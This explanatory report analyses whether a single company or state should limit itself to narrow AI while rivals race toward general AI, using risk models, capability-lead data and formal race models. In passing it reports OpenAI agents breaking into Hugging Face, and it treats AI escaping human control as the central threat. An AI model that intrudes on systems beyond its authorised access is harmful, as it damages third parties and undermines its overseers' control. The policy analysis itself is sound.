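# One-sided restraint to narrow AI while rivals pursue general AI

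## Narrow-only restraint and its one-sided form

Narrow-only restraint is a policy of building specialised AI systems but not general AI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of cognitive work. Its supporters usually want it to apply to everyone, by law or treaty. In its one-sided (unilateral) form, a single company or state adopts it while rivals that have made no such commitment keep developing more capable general systems. The two versions need separate arguments, because a good reason for everyone to stop may not justify one company or state stopping alone.

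The question became less hypothetical in late 2026. In October the Chinese company Moonshot AI deliberately weakened one skill of a general model before publishing it. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had put off training its next model without waiting for competitors to do the same. Neither company gave up general AI, though, and the kind of restraint matters a good deal to any argument about it.

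### Narrow and general systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes narrow AI as AI trained for a particular task or family of tasks, which must be retrained for anything else. One of his examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure. He describes general-purpose AI, such as GPT-4 and Claude, as able to handle a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for, and to learn new ones while in use. Narrow systems have also used far less computation, with AlphaFold taking about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

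Aguirre's second way of distinguishing narrow from general systems is by predictability, which is closer to why someone worried about safety would prefer narrow ones. A top chess program makes moves no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. A general model's range of behaviour is itself uncertain. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and the model acquired abilities its developers had neither intended nor expected. Narrow systems can still be harmful, however, and Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly than its narrowness alone suggests, even if it took no actions of its own.

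AlphaFold is easy to classify as narrow, but many products sold for a single purpose are harder to classify because they are built on a general model. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, a maker of programming tools, used Moonshot's general model Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. Developers also make small specialised models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger model. Aguirre expects more of this mixing of general and narrow AI if governments ever limit computation. For example, a developer might use half its allowance for general training and the rest to push one skill to a superhuman level. Some tasks are also broader than they look. Driving is nominally one task, but a car needs a lot of knowledge about the world to drive reliably.

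The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training computation for general-purpose models (a FLOP is one addition or multiplication), but a model's actual abilities can override it. In an example that PPC Land reproduces, a model above the threshold that can generate text but is competent only at transcribing speech does not count as general-purpose. The law firm Freshfields points out that a model below the threshold may still count if it performs a broad enough range of tasks. Under a test like this, a coding agent that keeps most of the breadth of its underlying general model would probably count as general, even if its maker calls it narrow.

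A narrow-only policy can therefore be read strictly or loosely. The strict reading forbids using a general model at any stage of making a product, which would exclude Composer 2. The loose reading forbids only developing general AI, so a company could rent a rival's general model and adapt it to one trade. The loose reading is far easier to follow, but it leaves the company paying and depending on rivals that develop the general AI it chose not to build.

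### Aguirre's universal proposal

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is among the fullest descriptions of what a world without the most dangerous general AI might look like, though it is not quite a narrow-only proposal. Aguirre attributes the danger to the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of tasks and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). He uses "full AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts. He would prohibit full AGI, as well as superintelligence, which would outperform human experts collectively.

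Systems that combine only two of the properties could go ahead, with a lot of care. A self-driving car is autonomous and competent but narrow. An "oracle" that answers questions but never acts can be both general and very capable. Aguirre worries least about systems that are strong in only one property, such as a bidding bot in an auction or a small language model. He admits the boundaries are hard to maintain, because greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and a highly general and capable system may be easy to turn into an autonomous one.

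Aguirre would enforce the prohibition by having governments cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, more than any developer had used when he wrote in March 2025, and cap running speed at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would report their usage well before reaching those limits. The caps are mainly meant to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre concedes that they are too blunt to prevent a disruptive AGI unless governments set them quite low, so he adds liability. Anyone who builds a system high in all three properties would be liable for the harm it causes, even without proof of fault. A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Licensing would come later, with requirements that increase with capability.

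He would build "Tool AI" instead of AGI. This includes narrow systems, passive oracles, general systems at human but not superhuman level, and composites of AI and ordinary software whose workings people can follow. Where a tool acts on its own, he wants the kind of guarantee engineers give in other safety-critical fields, with a numerical probability of failure and a justification for that number. The web edition of *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, suggests that the US government run an "Apollo project" for trustworthy systems instead of a race to AGI. The project would pay for security mechanisms on AI chips, methods of proving that software has a given property (such as a working off-switch), rewriting existing software to make it verifiably secure, and AI in science.

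Tool AI is thus a looser policy than narrow-only restraint. Aguirre thinks people could probably manage tools about as powerful as the leading models of early 2025, including general ones, whereas a narrow-only actor would develop no general models. A company that abandons general AI on its own gives up more than he asks everyone to give up, while others keep building the AI he considers dangerous.

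He does not expect anyone to stop first. The incentives, he writes, make it "very difficult for any party to unilaterally stop", so governments have to stop the companies and be bound by agreements themselves. In his sequence, the United States and China each decide for their own reasons not to build superintelligence, and a verified agreement follows. His argument for patience also depends on that sequence. If AGI has some great benefit that tools cannot supply, he says, humanity can wait until it is safe and almost everyone will still enjoy it. This is a fair point about humanity as a whole, but a single company or country that waits while others build has no such assurance, because it cannot control whether they wait too.

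### Three policies that an actor can adopt alone

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, discusses the one-sided case in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes two things an actor can do without anyone else's cooperation. It can burn a lead, which means getting far enough ahead that it can slow down to work on safety without falling behind. Or it can drop out of the race, slowing or stopping even though rivals will pass it. An actor might drop out because it thinks the risk of continuing is too high, or because it refuses to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It might also hope to reduce the pressure on others a little, or want to follow the rule it would like everyone in its position to follow.

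A developer that adopts lasting narrow-only restraint leaves the frontier (the most capable general models in existence, released or not). Public discussion often confuses this restraint with two other policies that let a company stay in the general-AI business.

One of these is a training halt, in which a developer stops training new general models but keeps selling the ones it has. Anthropic's delay is a small real example. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved the start of its next pretraining run (the long first stage of training) from November to January, while its current models stay on sale. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment projects, which aim to make AI systems do what people intend. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay.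 *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads the next company by three months, a six-week delay uses up half of that lead, so it is much closer to giving up a lead than to dropping out of the race.

A halt can go much further than this. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes one in which a frontier developer stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. The halt is conditional, because the developer resumes training if others do not pause. Irving was answering Scott Alexander's criticism of SURA, a strategy whose initials stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (Mowshowitz,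 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

A company that leaves general AI altogether stops training general models, as in a halt, but it also stops selling and improving the ones it has and moves its people and chips to specialised systems. The policy leaves open when, or whether, it will start again. These differences matter because most of the research concerns halts. A developer that has only halted still earns money from general models, still has a team that knows how to build them, and can threaten to resume, so conclusions that depend on any of these do not apply to a company that has left. Conclusions about what rivals do once a competitor is no longer ahead of them may well apply, and more strongly, because the absence lasts.

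The remaining policy is to remove one dangerous skill from a model that stays general. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to the company's account, discussed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising as it received more training after its initial stage. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though the security tasks seem to count slightly against this. Moonshot then removed the security data from both stages, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on all the data.

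The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. The version with all its data solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%. Removing data therefore reversed about a sixth of the improvement from the new training.

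The model lost little of its general usefulness. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Its restraint applies to hacking, and the company remains as committed to general AI as before.

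The example also shows the problem with one-sided restraint on a small scale. Moonshot itself reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so someone who wants a downloadable model for breaking into software can use that one instead.

### Who acts, and what there is to weigh

How much a one-sided step achieves depends heavily on who takes it. A leading firm's departure can change which system is the most capable in the world, while a trailing firm's general models are already behind the frontier. Moonshot AI is a trailing firm. It said in *Kimi K3* (2026), the launch announcement for its previous model, that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall. The gap is not large. Amodei puts US companies rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and Britain's AI Security Institute, in an estimate reported by The Decoder,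 put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025.

States, unlike companies, can bind every developer on their territory. A leading state has developers at the frontier or close behind it. The United States and China are leading states, and Aguirre says both must decide against superintelligence. A middle power, such as Japan or Canada, has economic weight but no frontier developer. For a middle power, narrow-only restraint mostly means not trying to enter the race, so such a state has much less to stop than a leading state does.

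Whoever the actor is, three quantities determine whether the step is worth taking. The first is the change in total risk from all developers, after the other developers have responded by adjusting their speed and their spending on safety. A developer that stops can bring the danger from its own future models to zero, but, as Carlsmith says, the actors who stay in the race continue to pose the risk it was trying to avoid.

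Restraint also means forgoing some benefits. Aguirre judges that humanity would lose "surprisingly little" by keeping to tools, though he grants that cures for diseases would take longer. When only one actor stops, the world loses even less, because rivals keep supplying general AI to any buyer. The loss falls on the actor itself, since a company gives up revenue, and a country gives up growth and scientific work if its government also keeps foreign models out.

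The third quantity is position lost to rivals: market share, military and economic strength, and a say in how the technology develops. One of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint is that it could unwisely cede ground to authoritarian governments. Aguirre doubts that this position is worth as much as the racers believe, because he thinks AGI would absorb its builder's power instead of adding to it. If he is right, a state that drops out loses little. But his argument applies to full AGI, and a restrained actor starts losing customers and influence to general models that fall well short of that.

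## How much total risk falls when one developer stops

A developer that gives up general AI removes the danger from its own future general models, but the total risk from all developers can fall by much less, or even rise. The result depends on what rivals do with the customers, researchers, chips and money that the developer leaves behind. Two simple models with invented numbers illustrate when stopping makes people safer.

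### Risk in proportion to effort

Suppose every unit of work on general AI adds a fixed amount of risk. A developer drops x units of effort, and each unit carried danger h. Rivals take up a share d of the abandoned effort, called the displacement rate, and each unit in their hands carries danger k. The exit removes risk xh and the rivals' expansion adds xdk, so total risk changes by

x(dk − h)

Total risk falls if this number is negative, which happens when d is below h/k.

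If a developer is more careful than its rivals, with h = 1 and k = 1.5, its exit lowers total risk only if rivals take up less than two thirds of its work. If it drops 10 units of work and rivals take up half, risk falls by 2.5, a quarter of what the developer might think it had removed. If they take up nine tenths, risk rises by 3.5. A developer exactly as careful as its rivals lowers risk by leaving unless they replace all of its work, and one less careful than its rivals lowers risk even then. This is a problem for one-sided restraint because the developers most willing to stop for safety's sake are probably the careful ones, whose exit helps least.

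A developer that restricts itself to narrow AI still builds specialised systems, so the formula needs another term for their danger. If the developer moves all its effort to these systems and each unit of effort carries danger n, the change in total risk is x(dk + n − h). With n = 0.1, the threshold for d drops from two thirds to 0.6. The value of n is presumably tiny for protein prediction, but it might not be for an expert virology system. The formula treats k as fixed, although rivals may spend more or less on safety after a competitor leaves.

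Proportional risk is a reasonable assumption for harms such as fraud and computer break-ins, which grow with the number of general models and how much people use them. It fits less well with the fear behind most proposals to stop, that a single system will escape human control and nobody will get a second try.

### When the first dangerous system decides the outcome

Suppose instead that everything depends on whether the first system able to take control away from people is safe. The number of developers then matters only if it affects when that system is built or who builds it. If the next rival would have finished L months after the leader, the leader's exit delays the system by at most L months and makes the rival its builder. The delay will be shorter if the rival hires the leader's researchers. If a developer that was never going to be first drops out, neither the date nor the builder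 changes, unless rivals speed up by using the resources it releases.

The limit of L months assumes that rivals don't depend on the leader's progress, but some may. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts also see other reasons for the shrinking gap. A company that relies on such distillation would slow down if the stronger model disappeared, and the delay could be longer than the measured lead.

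Whether the delay is worth having the rival build the system instead depends on how fast safety improves. Suppose the leader's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's, if finished on the same date, 15%, and that each extra month of safety work cuts the rival's risk by a constant fraction. With a two-month lead, each month has to cut the risk by more than 18% to bring it below the leader's 10%. With a seven-month lead, a little under 6% a month is enough. A leader that stayed in the race and used the same months for safety work would get the delay without leaving the rival to build the system, provided it really did slow down when the time came.

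The gap between 10% and 15% is open to dispute because it depends on how hard it is to make such a system safe. Who builds the system matters most if the problem is neither easy nor far beyond current methods. If it's easy, any competent developer that wants to keep control of its AI will solve it, and if it's far beyond current methods, even the careful leader will fail. Someone who thinks the problem is extremely hard should therefore worry less about which developer takes the lead, but also shouldn't expect much from two more months of research. For that person, the main value of the delay would be the time it gives governments to step in.

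### Where the abandoned effort goes

Customers would probably move fastest, since a narrow-only company would no longer sell them general models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts four substantive providers of closed models and says many people still pay for the most capable model because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Those customers would mostly go to the three remaining providers, and their payments would help finance those providers' next round of training.

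Other customers could switch to a cheaper model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three index points behind the leading closed model, at 60% of the price. A customer who switches pays the new supplier less than the old one, so rivals can take all of a company's customers without gaining enough revenue to fund an equal amount of research.

Where staff would go is harder to predict. A group of researchers left OpenAI in 2021 to put safety first, and by founding Anthropic they added a competitor to the race. By contrast, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI, so his work is presumably lost to both companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said he believed the company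 was trying its best. If a whole company left general AI, some of its researchers would probably do as Coxon did, and many others would join rivals and bring their knowledge of training methods with them.

Most of the chips would go to new users. Systems like AlphaFold need far less computation than general models, so a company that built nothing else would have little use for its largest data centres. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in June that demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models process) seemed to be growing much faster than supply. Rivals short of capacity would therefore have a strong reason to take over the company's data-centre contracts. They would use part of that capacity to serve their users instead of training new models, so they would replace a smaller share of the company's development work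 than of its chip use.

A state has more control than a company, because it can forbid general-AI work in every data centre on its territory. That could matter a great deal for the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with about 10% for China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Investors who want a stake in general AI can also put their money into a rival, which can expect higher profits with one fewer competitor. Epoch AI found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, so the money does not depend on any single developer. Some investors might take a leading company's exit as a warning and pull back, but it would be rash to count on that.

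All this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that for a company with three close competitors, the displacement rate is more likely to be above two thirds than below, at least in the long run. Rivals need months to sign contracts, hire people and put new capacity to work, so they can take over very little during a six-week halt. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and the company still released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. A lasting narrow-only policy gives rivals years to expand, so a low displacement rate observed during a short halt would not hold under such a policy.

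### How long the leads are

The top companies have short leads over one another. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into a single index of general capability. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, and Bogaart and colleagues reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a gain of about 1.6 points a month. At that rate, Google would be roughly two months behind, with no measurable gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies still held the top two places when Hong (2026) tested their newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

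Which model leads also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Users see even smaller differences. Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and in March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481, with xAI and Google in between (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 22-point gap means the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the votes.

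Leads used to be longer. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of its index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The 17 models that led between February 2024 and June 2026 stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. This median understates how long companies led, because some models were replaced by newer ones from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI was on top for more than six months. No company has had a lead that long recently. CA23, a critic of Anthropic's plan to get ahead and then slow down, expects the company to end up with a lead of less than a month to use for slowing down (CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*).

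Open-weight models are further behind, but they matter because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between a publicly available closed model first matching each major open model's score and the open model's weights becoming public. Several flagship releases were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no open model had passed it, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on that date.

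Other estimates of how far open models lag range from three to ten months, depending largely on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, up from about three in October 2025. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what open models can do on unfamiliar work.

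For a state, the relevant lead is over the best foreign developer. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The present gap may be smaller, since Raschka puts the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months behind, though on a different index.

These figures can go into the first-system model, but they compare released models, and the first dangerous system might well be unreleased. If only Anthropic or only OpenAI stopped, the other would be level or nearly level, so the delay would be a few weeks at most. If both stopped, Google would be about two months behind. If every American developer stopped, the delay would be between three and seven months on these estimates.

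### "If I don't, someone else will"

Developers and governments use short leads as a reason to continue. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in remarks quoted by Axios. Philosophers call this a replaceability argument, which holds that an act does no harm if somebody else would have done it anyway.

The argument is valid if the replacement would arrive about as soon, operate on about the same scale, and be at least as dangerous. In the proportional model, that means dk is at least as large as h. In the first-system model, it means the lead is too short for anyone to use. People who make the argument often show only that someone will build general AI eventually. That claim is much weaker and is compatible with a useful delay. The argument would have been weak coming from OpenAI in 2023, when GPT-4 was almost a year ahead of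 the next model to pass it, but it is far more convincing from a company tied for first place at the end of 2026.

Several developers can use the replaceability argument at once, even when it is valid. Anthropic and OpenAI can each point to the other and correctly say that stopping alone would barely move the date, yet stopping together could move it by about two months. So the argument counts against stopping alone but gives no reason to refuse a joint halt.

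Companies usually add that they would build the technology more safely than whoever replaced them. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), the AI researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res) describes this as the industry's excuse, which its leaders pair with the claim that they can't stop AI development. He is not sure whether the excuse makes it moral to build something that threatens everyone's life, but he thinks anyone who relies on it takes on a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it true.

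A developer's claim to be safer than its rivals also deserves suspicion, because every developer has a motive to believe it and they can't all be right. If a developer stays because it believes that k is 1.5, but its rivals are in fact as careful as it is, then leaving would have lowered total risk at any displacement rate below 1. Anthropic's claim has some support, even from a critic. CA23 says that Anthropic's models are plainly better behaved than OpenAI's, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, an influence it might lose by leaving.

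One reply to the argument is that delay is valuable even if someone else will build the system. Carlsmith (2026) stresses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safety work takes time, and this remains true even when AI systems do most of it. A month is worth more if those systems are good at research and are given the chips to do it. But Carlsmith also worries that delay could mean losing ground to authoritarian governments and create an "overhang", in which the means of building powerful AI pile up during a period of restraint and progress then comes in a rush. Chips would certainly pile up. The computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, so seven months of delay would leave the eventual builder with a supply about 70% larger.

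A developer can also move the people it no longer needs for general AI to safety work and products. This keeps them from joining rivals, which lowers the displacement rate, and their research may make everyone's models safer. In the proportional model, the effect of that research can be large. Suppose rivals already spend 30 units of effort and take up nine of the 10 that the careful developer drops. Their 39 units then carry a total risk of 58.5, which is 3.5 more than the total before the exit. Safety research that made every rival's work 6% less dangerous would cancel that increase. However, rivals would have to adopt the research, and some of it might have happened anyway.

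This reply is stronger for a halt than for a lasting narrow-only policy. A company that has only halted can still fund safety research with income from its general models and study models that were recently the best in the world. A narrow-only company has to fund the research from specialised products, and its own general models soon become too old to be good test subjects. It could study open-weight models instead, since researchers can examine their internal workings, but on Raschka's figures the best of them would be about three months behind the systems whose safety is in question.

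## How a leader's exit affects rivals' spending on safety

The danger of rivals' work, k in the proportional model, depends on how much they spend on safety, which depends partly on who is close behind them. A leader's exit changes who is competing, and could make the remaining companies more or less tempted to cut corners (spend less on safety to move faster). The best-known formal model of an AI race gives a simple rule for predicting which, though the rule relies on some strong assumptions.

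### The winner's safety depends on its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. A team that is 0.2 less capable than another can therefore match the other's score by setting its safety level 0.2 lower. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster that hits everyone with probability 1 − s.

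A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) give the example of a firm with e = 0.4, which regards a rival's safe win as 40% as bad as a disaster.

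Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and team A leads team B by a gap g. A's payoff from winning is s, so it wants as much safety as it can afford without losing, and B's temptation to overtake sets the limit. If B lets A win, B can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, B has to make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − g, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − g. Overtaking is worthwhile for B when

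s − g > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > g/e.

A can therefore raise its safety as far as g/e before B has a reason to overtake. If g/e is more than 1, A can afford complete safety. The winner's safety is

s = min(1, g/e).

A third team, C, has even more ground to make up than B, so it places no extra limit on A.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, A chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. B then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it waits or overtakes. If A chose 0.6 instead, B would expect 0.3 from waiting and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

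Now suppose A gives up general AI. B takes the lead, and its own lead over C determines how safe it can afford to be. If B is only 0.05 ahead of C, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If B is 0.4 ahead, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, A's exit makes the winner safer if B's lead over C is larger than A's lead over B was, and less safe if it is smaller. (If both leads are large enough for complete safety, the exit makes no difference.)

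This makes the case for one-sided restraint stronger than the replaceability argument suggests. In this model, a leader that is level with its nearest rival has no lead to give up for safety, so its exit can only help. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level and Google is roughly two months behind, so if either leader left, the other would have a lead of roughly two months. The model can't predict what level of safety that lead would produce, because nobody knows how much time a company saves by cutting a given amount of safety work.

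The optimistic case also requires B to use its whole lead to improve safety. B does so in the model because a team gains nothing from winning by a larger margin. A real company might instead use its lead to sell more or get further ahead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that evidence is limited on how well developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

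The model also holds capabilities fixed, but a departing leader's researchers and chips have to go somewhere. If most of them go to B, its lead over C grows. If they go to C and halve a 0.4 gap, safety falls from 0.8 back to 0.4, so A's exit brings no gain in safety.

The rule fits a lasting narrow-only policy better than a halt. If A only halted, it might return, so B would have to guard against A as well as C and could not use its whole lead over C for safety. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model make one permanent choice, while players in some other games, such as those in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), can pause and resume.

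### Numbers, information and enmity

An exit also leaves fewer teams in the race. Armstrong and colleagues compare fields of different sizes by drawing each team's capability at random, evenly between 0 and a maximum. They do this for three cases: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. With e = 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

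| What teams know | Three teams | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 33% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 53% | 42% |

Fewer teams means less danger in every row of the table, but the table compares fields of randomly drawn teams, so it doesn't show what happens when the most capable team leaves. When capabilities are public, the gap between the top two teams has the same distribution as the gap between the second and third. The average chance of disaster therefore stays at 53% when the leader leaves a field of three. If the leader leaves a field of two, the remaining team has no rival and chooses complete safety.

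Armstrong and colleagues find one case in which extra teams lower the chance of disaster. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions, then only weak teams take risks, and a large field is unlikely to consist entirely of weak teams. With a maximum capability of 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

Later models disagree about how the number of competitors affects safety. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), every competitor ends up with a product, and the least cautious one determines the chance of catastrophe. In equilibrium, all of them choose the same level of caution, and the competitor that most wants to win sets that level. When the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two competitors is the worst number, because a slightly riskier product is less likely to decide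 who wins in a larger field. With N competitors, the benefit of taking a little more risk is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.22 with three competitors and 0.25 with two. If a careful leader left a field of three, the other two would therefore become somewhat more reckless, but the exit could still make catastrophe less likely if the leader had been the most reckless.

In a later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), Polborn reached the opposite conclusion about the effect of having more firms. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the first to reach AGI gets a large reward. Splitting the same total resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. This implies that if a departing firm's rivals took over all its resources (a displacement rate of 1), more of the total would still go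 to safety than before the exit. This model seems closer to a race for the first dangerous system, while Polborn's earlier model better describes several companies selling risky products side by side.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that labs race less when there are fewer of them, although Gan fixes safety work at 5% of computation and lets only speed vary. With three labs, each puts 50% of its computation into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs, each puts in 11%, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. Gan set the three-lab figures as a scenario, so the direction of the change deserves more weight than its size.

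A leader's exit will probably also change what rivals know about one another. The company stops publishing test scores for new general models, but the runner-up learns from the announcement that it is now in front, and staff who join competitors bring knowledge of where their old employer stood. Armstrong and colleagues find that it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing only their own capability is safer than knowing everyone's at maximum enmity, but the reverse can be true at low enmity, provided that precautions slow teams a lot relative to differences in capability.

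*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the stronger state usually, but not always, wins. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, the race is less dangerous when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless small leads are decisive. An exit that shows B it is far ahead of C would therefore make the race safer, but one that shows B and C they are close could make it much more dangerous.

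Enmity matters because it determines how large a lead the winner needs for a given level of safety. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, and find that lowering it never increases the danger. In their derivation, though, only the runner-up's enmity counts, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. When A leaves, C's attitude to B replaces B's attitude to A. If C is so hostile that e = 1, even a lead of 0.4 allows B a safety level of only 0.4, the same level A had chosen before it left.

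Two American companies presumably mind each other's success less than the American and Chinese governments would. If a leader's exit turned a contest between American companies into one between countries, the greater enmity could therefore cancel the safety benefit of a wider lead. But if the United States stopped all its developers, the race might continue mainly among Chinese companies, whose enmity toward each other could be lower.

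A wide gap may also fail to reassure anyone if the laggard is hostile enough. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is fairly close will cut corners on safety for a chance at an advantage, and in that case the shared risk falls if it catches up. Following Armstrong and colleagues' rule would instead mean widening the gap.

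Rivals may also respond to the leader's safety research by speeding up, as they do in Gan's model. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But they raise the share of their computation spent on capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, the speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. At those rates, achieving the 6% cut in danger that offset displacement in the earlier example would require research that could cut danger by 8% or 9% if the labs did not speed up.

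### Short and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds rather than a single choice. In the basic version, two developers share some market income b in each round, and whoever finishes all W rounds first wins a much larger prize B. A safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed v, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Developers can always be safe, always be unsafe, or start safely and then copy the opponent's last move. In simulations with a population of 100, developers tend to imitate whoever is earning the most.

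In a short race, the prize matters far more than the market income. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per round on average. Two unsafe developers finish v times as fast but keep their earnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p)vB/2W. Both therefore earn more by being safe together if p is above 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), because an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between these thresholds, developers would be better off if all were safe, but imitation makes them unsafe.

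A larger group of developers is more likely to include one that cuts corners and wins, so a leader's exit should help a little. In a long race, income from each round outweighs the distant prize, and safe strategies take over even when the risk of a setback is 60%. At that same risk, unsafe development prevails in a short race.

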